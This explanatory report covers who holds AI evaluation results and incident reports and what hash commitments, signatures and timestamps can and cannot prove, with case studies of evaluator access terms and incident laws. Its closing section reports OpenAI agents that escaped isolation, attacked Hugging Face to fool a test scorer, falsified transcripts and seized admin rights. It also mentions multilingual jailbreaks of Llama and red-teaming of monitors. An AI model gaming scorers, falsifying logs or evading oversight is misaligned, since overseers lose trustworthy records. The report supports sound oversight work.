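# Third-party custody of AI evaluation results and incident reports, and what cryptographic commitments can and cannot guarantee

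## What are third-party custody and cryptographic commitment?

Third-party custody of AI test results means that someone other than the company that built an AI system holds the results of tests on it, or reports of things that went wrong with it, and controls who sees them. A cryptographic commitment fixes the content of a document without revealing it, so that anyone who sees the document later can check that nobody has changed it. Researchers propose commitments partly as a safeguard against abuse of custody, because whoever holds the only complete copy of a document can alter it, withhold it, or publish only the parts that suit them.

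In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that outsiders often could not tell whether an AI company kept to its published ethics principles. They recommended work on third-party auditing, audit trails for safety-critical systems and wider sharing of AI incidents. These measures were meant to support what they called verifiable claims, which are statements that evidence can count for or against, and someone has to keep that evidence once outsiders gather it.

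### Roles and records

The *developer* builds the AI system. The *evaluator* tests it and writes a report. The *custodian* holds the report and controls access to it. The *reader*, who may be a customer, a journalist or an official, relies on the report without having seen it produced. One organisation can fill two of these roles. For example, an evaluator is also a custodian if it keeps its own reports, and a regulator is also a custodian if it receives incident reports. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in March 2026, when a staff member of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking parts of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Anthropic was the developer, METR was the evaluator, and whoever kept the working notes was a custodian.

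A *record* is an evaluation result or an incident report, with its attached evidence. The score is only a small part of an evaluation result. A reader also needs to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, on which tasks and settings, what the model produced, and how the evaluator graded it. Charnock and colleagues would also include the limits of the assessment and any recommendations the developer has not yet acted on.

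An incident report describes an event. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most capable models, a report gives the date, the reasons the incident counts as critical, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model, according to the copy of the law hosted by Counsel Stack. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, sets out a longer list. The OECD reduced it from 88 criteria to 29, and seven of the 29 are mandatory.

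### Why anyone hands a record over

If the developer keeps the results, readers have only its word for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates unverified self-reported evaluations as providing "very little confidence" on their own. Publishing everything would deal with that problem but create others.

Some of the material is a trade secret that a competitor would like to read. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who work inside a company are likely to come across sensitive information, sometimes by accident. Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a test measures memory more than ability if its questions are in the model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites strong evidence of such leakage for roughly half of 31 models. It adds that running a test through the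 developer's ordinary interface gives the developer every question in plain text.

Other details are dangerous to publish. When *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the software flaws that an Anthropic model had found, more than 99% of them were still unpatched, so a full account would have helped attackers before it helped anyone else.

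*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave companies an average score of 34.4% on their commitment to third-party reporting of problems, and linked the low score to researchers' fear of legal reprisal. SB 53 does not remove that fear for outside testers because, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation. A custodian can accept a report and withhold its author's name. For this reason, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats reporter anonymity as one of seven basic dimensions of a reporting system.

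### Eight reports

Suppose an evaluator runs eight tests on one model. Each test measures the share of dangerous requests the model refuses, as a score from 0.0 to 100.0. The model scores above 95 on seven tests, but 61.4 on test 6, where the evaluator wrote the requests in a less common language. The evaluator sends all eight reports to a custodian.

The custodian could now change 61.4 to 96.4, or claim to have lost report 6. It could also publish the other seven reports unaltered and leave readers to conclude that the model refuses nearly everything. This last option is *selective disclosure*: publishing some records, or parts of a record, and withholding others in a way that changes what readers conclude. It requires no forgery, and developers can do it with their own results too. Trask and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues in which one leading company tried 27 private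 variants of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

By default, very little prevents the first of these manoeuvres. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) proposes a common format for tests of AI agents. According to the paper, the current release produces unsigned report files "that any party in the chain could edit". Hashes and signatures, both standard tools, are planned.

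A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. If the function is sound, there is no known practical way to recover an unpredictable file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash. Current examples include SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, and the SHA-3 family. Someone who recorded the hash of report 6 last month can therefore check today whether a file is the same report, without having kept a copy.

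A *digital signature* connects a file to a signer. The signer holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the file's hash and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but it does not show whose key it is, so somebody has to vouch for that. The scheme fails if the private key leaks, or if the body that certifies the public keys mishandles its own private key. Trask and colleagues describe these weak points for keys that manufacturers build into chips, but other keys have much the same ones.

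A custodian without the evaluator's private key cannot pass off an altered report 6 as the signed one. But a signature is not enough, because the evaluator can sign a second version. If the developer pressures the evaluator a month later, the evaluator can write and sign a milder report 6, and a reader who sees only that version will find its signature valid.

To get a *trusted timestamp*, the evaluator sends the hash of the report to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs them together with the hash. The service never sees the report. Its signature shows that the report existed by that date, though not how much earlier, and the reader has to trust the service's clock and key. The service's independence is important. For example, Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hashes for the software flaws that its models find, with 7,349 entries on 2 November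 2026. The "date committed" beside each hash comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic warns that this date can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash, so the date alone does not prove that the hash existed then.

### The commitment itself

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes a record without revealing it. The simplest kind is a hash of the record together with a *nonce*, a secret random number:

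C = H(record, nonce)

For report 6 the procedure runs as follows.

1. The evaluator draws a random nonce of 256 bits.
2. The evaluator computes C from the report and the nonce, and publishes C with a timestamp. Both the report and the nonce stay secret.
3. Later, someone who has the report and the nonce reveals them. This step is the *opening*.
4. The reader hashes the two together and compares the result with the published C.

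The last step works only if everyone turns the record into exactly the same bytes, since a stray space would change the hash. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) therefore prescribes the field order, spacing and character encoding of each document behind a ledger entry.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the two properties that a commitment must have. It must be *binding*, meaning that nobody can feasibly open the same C to two different records, and *hiding*, meaning that C by itself reveals nothing about the record.

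Binding depends on the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash. A cheating evaluator can choose both inputs, the harsh report and the mild one, and vary the nonces and wording. For a sound 256-bit hash, the search still takes about 2^128 attempts, or 3 followed by 38 zeros. Carlini and colleagues, who published SHA-3 hashes of their unpatched findings, explain their guarantee by the difficulty of recovering a document from its hash. That property is the right one for keeping a document secret, but strictly speaking, the difficulty of finding two inputs with the same hash is what stops a committer from cheating.

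The nonce keeps the committed value hidden. Suppose the evaluator commits to the score of test 6 without a nonce. Scores run from 0.0 to 100.0 in tenths, so there are only 1,001 possible values. Anyone with a laptop can hash them all in well under a second and see that 61.4 matches the published hash. The attack works because there are so few inputs to try, and it doesn't require reversing the hash function or finding a flaw in it. A whole report is harder to guess than a score, but the same attack works if the evaluator fills in a standard template and the rest of the text is predictable.

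With a 256-bit nonce, the attacker must also guess the nonce, which has 2^256 (about 10^77) possible values for each of the 1,001 scores. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all for a single score would take more than 10^51 years.

Each report needs a fresh nonce. If the evaluator used one nonce for all eight, the first opening would reveal it, and anyone could again find each of the other seven scores by hashing the 1,001 possible values. Anthropic's description of its ledger lists the fields that go into each hash, and the list doesn't include a nonce. This probably does little harm to secrecy, because the fields include long technical descriptions that an outsider could hardly reproduce word for word. However, someone with a leaked copy of a document could confirm with a single hash that it was genuine.

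No commitment can be both hiding and binding against an opponent with unlimited computing power, who could try every possible record and nonce. If only one record fitted C, the opponent would find it, and hiding would fail. If two or more fitted, a committer with the same power could open C to any of them, and binding would fail. At least one of the two properties therefore depends on certain computations being infeasible, and for hash commitments, binding always does.

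### Five kinds of trust

A reader of the eight reports has to trust that a record is unaltered, that it is true, that nothing is missing, that those who hold secrets keep them, and that someone will produce the record when readers need it. A cryptographic commitment's binding property addresses only the first of these.

A commitment lets a reader detect the custodian's edits. If the custodian publishes report 6 with the score changed to 96.4, the reader's hash will not match C, and the custodian cannot feasibly find a nonce that makes it match. This works only if the evaluator made the commitment before the custodian could edit the report and the reader gets C from another source. Otherwise, the custodian could replace the report and the commitment together.

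A commitment does not show that a record is true, because a false record can be committed and opened in the same way as a true one. If the evaluator mistyped 61.4 as 91.4 before committing, C preserves the mistake. Carlini and colleagues say of their own hashed files that "they could be empty". *MathLedger* (2026), a system that bundles an experiment's files with their hashes, warns that its check does not validate correctness, safety or legal compliance. Even a correctly computed score can mislead. In a certification scheme whose commitments worked as designed, Luck and colleagues built a model that scored over 99% on the audit dataset and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind. Enclaves (sealed-off areas of a computer chip) and zero-knowledge proofs (which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else) can establish how a score was produced, which is only part of what a reader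 wants to know.

Binding also does not reveal whether a report is missing. Seven published reports can match their seven commitments while an eighth is withheld. If the evaluator had published all eight commitments together, a reader could count them and notice the missing report, but the list would not reveal a ninth test that nobody had committed to. In 2026, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* noted that one publicly known flaw was absent from the ledger, though Anthropic's November dashboard does list it. Garrity could spot the omission because the flaw was already public, and he could not have detected it from the hashes. Transparency logs go further than a plain list of commitments. They are public lists designed so that outsiders can catch an operator who removes entries.

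Hiding only prevents people from learning the report's contents from C. The custodian still has the full text of report 6, including the dangerous requests, and an employee could leak it without changing any hash. Opening a commitment also reveals everything that went into the hash, so an evaluator who expects to publish the score but keep the requests private has to commit to them separately from the start.

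Production on demand depends least on the mathematics. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking how a hired company trained a model, separately assumes that commitments are binding and that the company keeps the evidence behind them available. If a custodian deletes report 6, C remains intact but is useless. Losing the nonce is nearly as bad, because readers may have the report but no way to match it to C. Anthropic's rules for its ledger allow for a milder case. If the company clears a finding's disclosure after publication, the hash stays on the ledger permanently, but the company withholds the report text and the document behind the hash, so a reader who did not save a copy has nothing left to check.

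## Who holds AI evaluation results today, and who decides what is published?

Most evaluation results stay with the model's developer. Outside evaluators hold some of the rest, usually under confidentiality agreements with the developer, and government institutes hold others. A developer can withhold its own results and can often redact or delay an outside evaluator's report. A government institute depends less on the developer, but officials above it can stop it from publishing.

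### Results that stay with the developer

In November 2026, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that companies still did much of the testing themselves. Outsiders usually see the results in a *system card*, a report that a company issues with a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, these cards often mention results but can give little detail about how testers reached them.

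Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 has a public and a private version, and METR read both. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

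The public statement agreed with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate came to the line and how unsure the company was. These omissions mattered because the speed-up bears on Anthropic's own warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Publishing a hash of the private report would have fixed its wording without revealing any of it.

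### Evaluators under confidentiality agreements

An outside evaluator who wants to test a model before release needs the developer's permission, and the developer attaches conditions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, collected eight developers' conditions for a 2025 indicator. Many of the entries come from the companies' survey answers.

| Developer | What outside evaluators could publish |
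|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Tests before release: only with prior approval. Independent tests of the released model: freely |
| Google DeepMind | No publication right listed; DeepMind staff write the reports |
| xAI | Their own reports, after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own reports without approval, once the model is out |
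| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | No information |

OpenAI's approval right therefore covered the period when a bad result could still have changed the release decision. OpenAI also wrote its own summaries of evaluators' findings and had the final say over what went into the system card, though the evaluators checked the summaries for factual accuracy. METR was still able to publish its complete report on GPT-5 online.

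Google DeepMind controlled more of the process itself. Its outside testers chose their own methods, then handed over their analyses, raw data and test materials. DeepMind staff rated the severity of the problems and wrote the reports, and the company did not name the testers. If the evaluator of the eight tests worked on these terms, the developer's staff would write report 6. The evaluator would have no independent report to commit to, but it could commit to the raw data before handing it over.

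Developers also influence a report through the time they allow for it. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before its release. NPR reported that it received four and had to narrow its assessment. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an assessment often needs 20 business days or more. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

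Evaluators have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. METR acknowledged in one of its reports that its work with unreleased models and its free use of companies' products give it an incentive to keep relations cordial, though it says it otherwise takes no payment from the companies. It also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. These disclosures help readers judge how much weight to give a report, but they don't show whether the ties softened any particular sentence.

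### What Anthropic and OpenAI sought in October 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies were preparing to host *embedded* evaluators, who work inside the company with some of the access employees have.

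In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October. These people said the companies still wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people described other precautions under discussion, such as having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

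Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by firms new to the work while those firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

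By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have shifted, according to one person familiar with them. The evidence for both the original demands and the shift is thin because it comes from people Reuters did not name. But Anthropic's reply confirms that it wanted approval rights over at least some evaluators, and OpenAI did not specify in its reply how much it would treat as confidential.

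Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. Such contracts can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose this condition on the firms they work with, but it has a wider effect in an evaluation because the evidence for an unfavourable finding may be confidential.

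METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, had this difficulty when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI first planned to give them two days on site, but they ended up with six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that the report lost nothing else important to their conclusions.

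They also admitted that they had worried a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is probably more important than the redactions, because readers can see a redaction, or at least a note that there was one, but can't see that an evaluator decided not to write a sentence. A commitment to the finished report would bind the evaluator to the softened version.

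### The terms in November 2026

Anthropic settled some of its terms two days after the Reuters story. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, publication rights vary with access. Evaluators with a narrow assignment, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators with broader access do not, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR has the most access and similar publication rights: Anthropic cannot veto its findings but can insist on narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the missing text.

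METR explained at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. This sounds broader than the narrow redactions described three weeks earlier, though the two descriptions may refer to different agreements. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them, with the stated aim of protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

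METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't interpret that evidence for themselves, so they have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

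OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four assessors, each with different terms: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of a six-week pilot. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment for the work and has editorial control of its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, and can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

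The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although Transluce will test at least one. The board committee receives the complete findings. Suppose the evaluator in the running example worked under this rule and ran test 6 on an internal model and the other seven on a released one. The committee would see all eight reports and the public would see seven, even if everyone followed the agreement and no one altered a number.

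Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers, will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers will struggle to check that limit, because they can't see the redacted passage. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

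The other two agreements are less clear about publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish what it learns. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed in October.

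Critics focused on access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Even if this answer is fair, evaluators cannot record evidence they never see, so limits on access affect the public record as much as redactions do.

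Developers can also delay publication. OpenAI's September principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Delay makes sense for a flaw that attackers could exploit. The argument is weaker for a finding about the company's own safety practices, because early publication may be what prompts the company to fix the problem.

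### Government institutes

Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models, often before release. They don't depend on a developer's goodwill to survive, but they answer to ministers or to an administration, and a study from October 2024 suggests how this can affect publication.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a two-day exercise with the AI safety organisation Humane Intelligence at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. About 40 researchers attacked several AI systems, including Meta's Llama model and a tool for generating video avatars. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. In one finding, which closely resembles test 6 of the running example, Llama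 gave out information about joining terrorist groups when researchers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

NIST never published the completed report. Several unnamed people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that the agency had held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. One participant suspected political resistance to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government's interest had shifted towards AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. NIST and its parent, the Department of Commerce, declined to comment.

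Nobody has given an official reason, and the unofficial ones come from anonymous sources. Publishing a full list of 139 working attacks would have been dangerous, so safety could have justified withholding part of the report. But none of the people quoted gave that reason, and NIST could have published a summary without the methods. Company representatives attended the exercise, so they had a chance to learn about the flaws. The public found out because participants talked to journalists.

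### The case for withholding

Some evaluation details should stay private. The clearest guidance on which ones is *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the Canadian member of an international network of government testing bodies. It takes maximum transparency as the default, with exceptions for three kinds of material.

Some evaluation datasets are hazardous to publish. For example, a test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon may need detailed questions and correct answers about building one. The Canadian guidance recommends that evaluators describe how they created and checked such a dataset, perhaps giving invented examples, but share its contents only with vetted recipients who need them.

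The next exception covers methods of attack, because a full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. Evaluators can send the full account securely to the developer or a government institute and publish a high-level description.

The last is test questions that evaluators want to reuse, which have to stay out of later models' training data. A developer could use published questions to generate similar training material, so the Canadian guidance concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially. It notes that evaluators still disagree about how much.

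Trade secrets are not on this list, but developers have a serious argument for protecting them too. Anthropic describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. It also redacted METR's report partly for safety, because METR was assessing how much AI speeds up AI research, and details of how Anthropic does this could help other developers go faster. Evaluators can also leak information. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in March, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

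The Canadian guidance calls this kind of withholding "selective disclosure" and recommends it. This report uses the term only for omissions that change what readers conclude, and an evaluator can withhold a lot without doing that. The guidance recommends publishing at least the test's purpose and method, the exact model and settings, the result's limits and uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. For test 6, the evaluator could publish the score of 61.4 and keep every dangerous request private. If the test contained 1,000 requests, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 58 to 64, so chance alone would not explain the gap between this score and the other seven.

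Whether to publish the language of the requests is harder to decide. The language probably explains the low score, and a reader who speaks it has good reason to want to know. It is also the most useful thing an attacker could learn from the report. Trade secrets create the same difficulty. A person with knowledge of past dealings with AI companies told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. If a custodian removes the name of the language from report 6, readers can't tell from the redacted page whether the custodian is protecting the public or the developer.

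## Who holds AI incident reports, and what have holders of such reports withheld?

Developers write most of the reports about failures of their own AI systems, and they keep the logs on which those reports are based. Reports required by law go to a government office that keeps them confidential. Aviation and medicine have had similar reporting systems for decades, and in both fields a public agency has withheld safety records that it later had to release.

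### Why an incident is harder to check than a test

A reader who doubts report 6 can ask another evaluator to put the same requests to the same model. If the new score is close to 61.4, it no longer matters much who held the report in the meantime. An incident report describes something that happened once and can't be rerun, so readers have to judge it by whatever evidence survives.

Most of that evidence consists of logs. They are especially important for AI agents, which use other software to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report on a compromised agent should contain. An agent assembles its tools, data sources and helper agents as it runs, so the conditions that led to an incident may never have existed during testing. The logs may come from several machines whose clocks disagree.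 The people involved may also give different accounts, and according to the paper, there may be no single true version.

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short when an attack corrupts an agent little by little, because the early logs could be gone before anyone notices the attack.

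A report can also harm whoever makes it. An employee who describes a failure in detail may be easy to identify, since few people were in a position to see it. Brundage and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that when a company shares an incident, its own reputation suffers while everyone else benefits. They proposed a neutral third party that would sign a confidentiality agreement with each developer, collect its private incident information and anonymise it. The same party or another body would run a database of the results.

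This would make the third party a powerful custodian, because once it has removed the names, dates and product details, readers can't compare the published account with the original. Commitments could help if the developer committed to each field of the report separately, so that the third party could withhold the company's name and open the rest. But anonymising usually involves rewriting, and a rewritten sentence no longer matches its commitment. Readers would have to trust the third party for every passage it had reworded, and trust the developer to have handed over all its incidents. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that showing that it had would take additional mechanisms. Employees who fear being identified may need a different arrangement, such as an escrow that keeps their report sealed until a stated condition is met.

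### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). Members of the public can also send reports, but the office has to review only the developers' reports.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, still gives developers less time to report incidents than California does.

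The EU AI Act imposes two separate duties to report incidents. Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". It has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
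|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer establishes that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
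| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for the most widespread harms and disruption of critical infrastructure |

Both American laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, but a later EU law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The rules that define a high-risk system are in the same chapter as those requirements, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect until those dates.

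The public sees very little of what these offices receive. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. Starting in 2027, the California office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information. New York's office must do something similar from 2028. Both must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. The two EU articles don't provide for the publication of individual reports, and the Act binds the authorities that receive them to confidentiality.

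California's legislature justified this secrecy by finding that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. A developer may also write more frankly if its competitors can't read the report. But secrecy means the public can't tell whether an office received two reports in a year or two hundred, at least until the yearly summary appears.

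An office could publish a commitment to each report on the day it arrived, though neither American law requires this. Outsiders could then count the reports, and an auditor allowed to read them could check that none had changed. Both laws say that a developer who learns more after its initial report "may" file an amended one. With a commitment to each version, nobody could pass off the amended report as the original.

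Deadlines are harder to enforce. Suppose a developer discovers an incident on 1 March, reports it to California on 20 March and claims to have discovered it on 10 March. If the developer routinely committed to its internal incident notes and had an independent service timestamp the commitments, the state could ask it to reveal the notes it committed to in early March. But a developer that planned to lie about the date would not commit to its early notes.

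A commitment also can't help with incidents that nobody has to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a critical safety incident, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois. Three of its four categories require actual harm, at minimum bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether a case meets these conditions until someone has investigated it, and that reports are partly meant to prompt investigations.

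Even when an incident must be reported, the report to California has to contain only the four items described earlier, which do not include logs. SB 53 requires developers to keep documents for five years, but only the unredacted versions of those they publish in redacted form.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access was discovered only in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September.

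These are two different delays. No incident report existed until August, so no one could have committed to one earlier. Only a commitment to the system's activity logs, made automatically as the system ran, could have made later changes to the June evidence detectable. Even then, someone would have had to search the logs to find the access.

The later delay lasted between ten and about forty days. Ten days would be within California's limit but far outside New York's, though neither law requires a developer to notify a foreign government. A timestamped commitment to the first internal report in August would have let Australian officials establish afterwards how long someone had known. It would not have alerted them, because a hash doesn't reveal which country or system a report is about.

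### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agents were its own. Outside investigators published their findings on 26 August. This case is much better documented because METR and Redwood Research could examine much of the evidence and wrote at length about what they could not establish.

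OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

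The main evidence OpenAI gave the investigators was a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to supply the data they requested. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident.

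The selection of transcripts affected what they understood. For the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, which OpenAI had found with a simpler search for any agent in the test that had used the main message board. Until then they had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Nobody suggests that OpenAI meant to mislead them. But their earlier drafts were wrong on this point even though the transcripts were genuine and unaltered, so commitments to the 285 transcripts would have matched without exposing the error.

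To check the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most of the transcripts had small gaps, however, so the set captured only a bit over 90% of what the agents had done there. This check works because an omission from one record shows up when it is compared with the other. Both records came from OpenAI, so the check is weaker than it would be with two independent sources, but OpenAI would have had to remove matching material from both to defeat it.

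The agents themselves may also have tampered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they researched how to falsify them. Some ran one command while the transcript showed another. METR found such falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts. All were small and obvious experiments, but METR acknowledged that it could have missed subtler ones. By 19 July agents had also obtained administrator rights over the computers that hosted the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board for the investigators until 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in any important way but could not rule it out.

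A commitment to the copy made on 20 July would have preserved any such alterations. To expose them, OpenAI would have needed to hash each entry as it was written and store the hashes where the agents could not reach them. Even those hashes would not have exposed the falsified commands, because those entries were false when written.

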